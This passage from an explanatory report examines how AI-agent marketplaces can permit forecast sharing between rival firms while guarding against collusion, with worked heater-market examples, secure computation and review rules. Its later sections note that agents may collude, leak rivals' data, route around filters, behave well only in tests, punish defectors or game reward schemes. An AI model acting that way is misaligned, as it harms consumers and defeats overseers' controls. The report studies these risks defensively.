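In their model, manufacturers decide how much to produce before they know how strong demand will be. Each has some private evidence, such as advance orders, and chooses whether to report it to a platform. The platform adds random noise to every report, combines the reports with any evidence of its own, and sends the resulting estimate only to the firms that contributed. More accurate evidence counts for more:

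estimate = V × (sum of noisy reports / (τ + m) + platform's evidence / τₚ)

V = 1 / (1/u + k/(τ + m) + 1/τₚ)

Here *u* is the variance of demand, *τ* is the error variance of each firm's evidence, *m* is the variance of the added noise, *τₚ* is the error variance of the platform's evidence, and *k* is the number of contributors.

**Why noise alone fails with two firms.** Suppose two heater makers face a price that falls by £1 for every extra thousand heaters they produce. Demand moves the price up or down with a standard deviation of £10, and each maker's evidence about demand has an error of the same size. That evidence adds £8,000 to each maker's expected profit if they keep it private, but only about £7,410 if they pool it without noise. For the reason explained earlier, each maker gains less from knowing more about demand than it loses from its rival knowing more.

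Noise makes a maker's report less useful to its rival, but it also makes the pooled estimate less useful to the maker. With the platform's evidence left out, each maker's loss from joining changes as follows:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Loss from joining |
|---|---|
| None | £590 |
| £3 | £690 |
| £10 | £370 |
| £30 | £60 |

In this example, a little noise increases the loss, but more noise shrinks it towards zero because the makers then share almost nothing. Liu and Rahimian prove that with two similar firms, no amount of noise turns the loss into a gain.

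If the platform has independent evidence of demand, a maker that joins gets information that its rival didn't supply. In the example, both makers join without any noise if the error in the platform's evidence has a standard deviation below about £23. The platform's evidence can therefore be much less accurate than the makers' own.

Suppose this error is £30. Joining without noise now costs each maker about £240. Adding noise hides the makers' reports from each other but leaves the platform's evidence intact, so both makers gain by joining once the noise has a standard deviation of just over £24.

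Larger groups may need neither noise nor platform data, since a firm that leaves loses everyone else's evidence. Without either, and with evidence as accurate as in the example, three or four makers would not pool their evidence, but five would. If the error in each maker's evidence exceeded about £12.70, no number of makers would be enough. The platform also has to make joining worthwhile no matter how many others have joined, or the pool may stop growing with only some of the makers in it. Liu and Rahimian add that better-informed firms may need more noise, because their reports help rivals most.

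**How noise affects welfare.** When the estimate is less accurate, output follows demand less closely. Liu and Rahimian conclude that noise lowers consumer surplus, profits and total surplus once firms have joined, so a platform should add only as much as it needs to get every firm to join. Their welfare formula assumes that firms act only on the pooled estimate, but their analysis of who joins assumes that firms also keep using their own exact evidence. The table recalculates the example under the second assumption, with an error of £30 in the platform's evidence, and shows only the gains from information about demand.

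| Arrangement | Would both makers join? | Buyers | Both makers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pool | – | £12,000 | £16,000 | £28,000 |
| Pool without noise | No | £15,080 | £15,080 | £30,160 |
| Pool with the least sufficient noise | Yes | £12,580 | £15,780 | £28,360 |
| Platform's own estimate only | Yes | £12,490 | £16,160 | £28,650 |

Buyers do best with the least noise that works, as the paper concludes. The makers prefer more noise, and here their gain from it slightly exceeds the buyers' loss, so the paper's rule holds for consumer surplus but not for total surplus. The last row matters more to a designer, because buyers would get £490 of their £580 gain from the noisy pool if the platform sent out its own estimate and collected no reports. A marketplace should therefore find out how much buyers gain from its own data before it asks rivals for theirs.

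The model assumes that firms compete and report honestly, and it doesn't test whether the pool helps them collude. The pool might do so, because a reliable demand estimate would help cartel members tell a weak market from secret overproduction. A marketplace should therefore run the paired trial described earlier with and without the intermediary, and compare prices as well as planning costs.

### When the intermediary becomes the hub

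Critics object that an intermediary with every rival's data is well placed to run a cartel. At the conference MLex covered, Ashley Walters, an assistant attorney general in Washington, DC, said that AI can act as the hub of a conspiracy whose members never contact one another directly.

A mediator can sometimes obtain honest reports of demand from rivals that would ignore one another's public messages. In Dai and Merotto's model, it can do this by sometimes telling sellers when all of them have reported weak demand. The exchange leaves no seller worse off, but it harms consumers, which gives the objection some support.

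Daniel Graulich, an adviser to an FTC commissioner, told the same conference that enforcers should examine how much of the market a shared tool covers, whether firms exchange competitively sensitive information through it, what limits apply to sharing, and whether each firm can access only its own inputs. The platform in Liu and Rahimian's model does badly on these tests because it covers every maker, collects private evidence of demand, and returns an estimate built partly from rivals' reports. The estimate is also close to pricing information, because the makers' total output determines the price.

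An intermediary that sends out an estimate based only on its own data does much better, provided those data don't come from the sellers' transactions. Weather forecasts and shoppers' searches would qualify. Where a pool of rivals' data is worth the risk, for example during a shortage, these safeguards address the main dangers:

- The intermediary releases a quantity or a match, and never a recommended price.
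- Agents that set prices can't see the result.
- Its owner earns nothing from higher prices, which rules out a marketplace paid by commission on sales.
- Customers' representatives and auditors can inspect the software and test it with invented data.

These conditions also help firms know whether rivals' non-public data feed back into pricing decisions. Morrison Foerster reports that the Justice Department advises firms to know this. The conditions can't make an exchange lawful if the law prohibits it outright.

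### Secure computation

*Secure multiparty computation* lets firms calculate a joint result without showing their data to anyone, including the intermediary. Suppose four retailers want manufacturers to know their total demand. One retailer splits its forecast of 12,000 into 5,300, −1,900 and 8,600, and sends each number to a different server. The others split their forecasts in the same way. Each server adds up the numbers it receives, and the three sums add up to the total demand. In practice the arithmetic wraps round at a fixed limit, so each number looks random on its own. The numbers reveal nothing about any single retailer unless those from all three servers are combined.

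*Secure Computation and Trustless Data Intermediaries in Data Spaces* (2024) distinguishes input parties, which supply data, from compute parties, which run the calculation, and result parties, which receive the answer. In the heater market, those would be the retailers, the three servers and the manufacturers. If the retailers are not result parties, they don't learn the total from the calculation.

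The method doesn't stop a retailer from entering a false figure. It also doesn't stop people from working out a firm's data from the results, as they can with ordinary averages, so limits on queries still matter. The system in *An Enhanced Approach to Cloud-based Privacy-preserving Benchmarking* (2018) calculates each measure on fixed dates instead of on demand, which would also prevent an agent from running thousands of overlapping queries.

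Sums and averages are easy to compute this way, but negotiation is harder. One protocol in the *Proceedings of the 20th International Conference on Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support* (2025) keeps even tentative agreements secret, but approximates some steps because division and exponentiation require a lot of computation. Free text is harder still. Duddu and He report in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) that running a language model under encryption can take hundreds of seconds per *token*, roughly a short word. At 200 seconds per token, a 60-token message would take more than three hours.

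One proposed design runs the model unencrypted inside secure hardware that outsiders can't read. The hardware signs a statement, called an *attestation*, of exactly which program it is running. Duddu and He found that a model could still reveal confidential inputs in its answers, so they trained it not to repeat them and added a monitor that rewrites risky answers. Firms still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the design doesn't cover attacks that infer secrets from timing or power use. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025) adds that the model should keep no memory between uses, and that the parties should agree beforehand on which inputs and outputs are allowed.

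Secrecy of this kind can also protect a cartel. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) proposes sealed negotiations in which AI agents for an inventor and an investor can discuss an invention in full inside secure hardware. If they make no deal, the program deletes the conversation. This helps protect inventors from having their ideas stolen. If rival retailers' pricing agents negotiated the same way, the program would delete the evidence of a failed attempt to fix prices. A marketplace should seal fixed calculations, such as totals and matches, and keep free conversation between rivals in a log that an investigator can open.

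A sealed channel may also preserve less coordination than its designer expects. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) asked ten models to answer an investor's questions about an invention and scored how much they revealed, from 0 to 1. The models averaged 0.30 when told the channel was insecure and 0.45 when told it was secure. A successful attestation raised the average only to 0.47, and three models revealed less than before. A failed attestation cut the average to 0.09. The attestations were simulated, and a firm's own model may behave differently, so the designer should test whether agents use a secure channel before paying for one.

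### Separate agents and prior approval

A retailer can split its delegate into two agents that share no memory. The planning agent exchanges forecasts with suppliers and orders stock, while the pricing agent sees only the firm's costs, current stock and public prices. The supply chain still benefits from the forecasts, but the pricing agent doesn't see what the planning agent learns about rivals, which it could use to raise prices.

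The pricing agent still needs some information, such as whether the retailer has too many heaters in January and should discount them. It should receive the stock level but not the messages that influenced it. Even the stock level can reveal a little about a rival's plans, because the planning agent may have ordered less after hearing about them.

Instructing agents to keep secrets is a poor substitute for giving them separate access to data. *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) examines a project manager's agent that asks another agent for a team's total staff cost. The total would be enough, but when agents share a goal and information flows easily between them, the one holding the records tends to disclose more than necessary. A designer can test the separation by giving the planning agent two different versions of a rival's forecast while holding stock constant.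 If the pricing agent's prices change systematically, information is leaking from the planning agent to the pricing agent. People can also undo the separation, for example by training both agents on the same logs. Separation does not prevent tacit collusion, which requires only public prices.

Finally, a marketplace can hold an unusual exchange until a person approves it. This allows coordination that no message format covers, and it suits rare, high-stakes agreements such as a joint pause in sales. It works badly for routine messages, because reviewers become slow or approve everything by habit. Reviewers may also share the compliance department's bias towards refusal.

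The marketplace should publish its decisions with confidential details removed, because uncertainty about what is allowed deters legitimate requests. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that unclear rules could discourage AI companies from sharing incident reports, even though sharing them may be unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns. Urgent safety warnings should go out at once and be reviewed afterwards.

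### Matching the restriction to the coordination

The defaults below apply where a marketplace has no estimates of its own yet.

| Coordination | Default restriction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts sent to a supplier | Private fixed format, planning agents only | The supplier needs quantities and dates but not prices |
| Demand forecasts among rivals | The platform's own estimate, with a noisy pool only if it adds enough | Direct exchange reveals rivals' plans |
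| Technical standards | Logged open channel, for agents with no commercial data | Useful proposals are hard to foresee |
| Performance comparison | Delayed averages from an intermediary or secure computation | Old figures still reveal inefficiency |
| Joint purchasing | Independent negotiating agent with a separate memory for each member | Members don't need one another's plans |
| Warnings of danger | Fixed format, immediate delivery, later review | Delay exposes more people to harm |
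| Incident reports | Intermediary that removes names | The pattern matters more than the firm |
| Use of a shared resource | Limit set by an independent body, logged discussion of how to meet it | Rivals could set the limit too low |
| Joint pauses and other unusual agreements | Prior approval with an end date | They restrict output, and the benefit depends on the case |
| Rivals' planned prices | Ban | The exchange rarely has a benefit that another route can't provide |

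### One request, from start to finish

In August, the four heater retailers ask the marketplace to let their delegates post November forecasts on the shared channel. The marketplace first asks who would receive the forecasts. The manufacturers need them but the other retailers don't, so the marketplace rules out the shared channel.

It then uses the test described earlier to find which fields the manufacturers need for their production plans. Product, quantity and delivery week change the plans considerably. The date of a retailer's promotion changes them only slightly once the agents know that the extra demand is temporary, so a yes-or-no field for temporary demand replaces the date.

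Next, the marketplace compares four rules. The four forecasts are worth £5,100 each, as calculated earlier, or £20,400 in total. The retailers expect to sell 48,000 heaters between them, so a £12 overcharge lasting all month would cost shoppers £576,000. Suppose the retailers compete if they have no channel, and the chance of a price floor, estimated from trials, is 5 per cent with an open channel, 0.5 per cent with a private format and 0.2 per cent if manufacturers see only the retailers' total. Sharing only the total would lose 40 per cent of the planning benefit, because manufacturers couldn't tell which retailer needed heaters when.

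| Rule | Planning benefit lost | Expected overcharge | Running cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logged open channel | £0 | £28,800 | £500 | £29,300 |
| Private fixed format | £1,020 | £2,880 | £1,000 | £4,900 |
| Retailers' total only | £8,160 | £1,152 | £1,500 | £10,812 |
| Ban | £20,400 | £0 | £0 | £20,400 |

A designer who considered only the ban and the open channel would choose the ban, but the private format costs less than a quarter as much as the ban. It remains the cheapest option unless its chance of producing a price floor is above about 1.5 per cent, three times the estimate. If 200 simulated seasons produced no price floor, the marketplace could rule out a chance that high with 95 per cent confidence.

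A trial with the combined task then finds a leak. One manufacturer's agent, which serves all four retailers, tells one of them that another has ordered heavily. The marketplace requires a separate memory for each customer and repeats the trial. The final rule has these terms:

- A retailer's planning agent may send a forecast only to a manufacturer's production agent.
- The message contains a product, a quantity rounded to the nearest hundred, a delivery week, a yes-or-no field for temporary demand, and a reference to any earlier message it corrects.
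- The manufacturer keeps each retailer's data separate, and the agent that sets prices in its own web shop can't see them.
- The marketplace delivers and logs every message.
- Any other request goes to a reviewer, who answers within one working day. Safety warnings go out immediately.
- The rule expires at the end of February unless the marketplace renews it after a new trial.

### Keeping the rule up to date

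When the marketplace blocks a message, it should tell the sender which term the message broke and how to appeal. The appeal should record what the exchange was for, what the sender did instead and what was lost as a result. Someone outside the team that runs the filter should decide the appeal, within hours if goods are waiting. If the reviewer finds that the block was a mistake, the marketplace releases the message, corrects the filter and looks for similar cases. Too precise a notice could teach colluders how to evade the filter, so the marketplace can name the broken term without revealing the detection threshold.

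Appeals will miss many false blocks, because a delegate that finds another route may not appeal. The reviewer should also read a random sample of blocked messages. In the earlier example, 490 of the 670 exchanges that the filter flagged were legitimate, so a random sample of 100 flagged exchanges would include about 73 legitimate ones, even if nobody had appealed. The marketplace can ask firms separately about messages their delegates never tried to send.

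Idowu and colleagues warn that agents may find ways round structural restrictions unless someone periodically revises or randomises them. The marketplace should repeat the trial on a fixed schedule and whenever a large firm changes its model, a new type of seller joins, or prices move in a way that costs don't explain. Each trial should use new demand patterns so agents can't learn to behave well only in the test.

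With an expiry date, the marketplace has to justify the rule again and gets a regular chance to add fields. The heater rule expires after the winter season, because if permission to send forecasts lapsed in October, the shelves could be empty in November. The marketplace should also decide in advance what happens if the review runs late. For a routine forecast, a short automatic extension does less harm than a sudden ban.

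Agents need a way to report collusion that the filter doesn't block. Reports should go directly to an investigator, outside the normal message format. Rivals shouldn't see them, because Idowu and colleagues expect that colluding agents may learn to punish defectors. A marketplace that earns commission on prices shouldn't be the only recipient. Lawyers for the agent's firm also need a copy quickly, because under the US leniency policy the firm can lose its place to another that reports first. According to Morrison Foerster, Justice Department official Daniel Glad urged companies in September to seek a *marker*, which holds a firm's place in the queue, before they finish their own investigations.

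If agents are rewarded for reporting collusion, one might accuse an honest rival, or a group might take turns colluding and confessing to collect the reward. The investigator should check each report against the marketplace's logs before punishing anyone, and an agent should get immunity only for its first offence. Because new versions of an agent are easy to create, the marketplace should count offences by principal.
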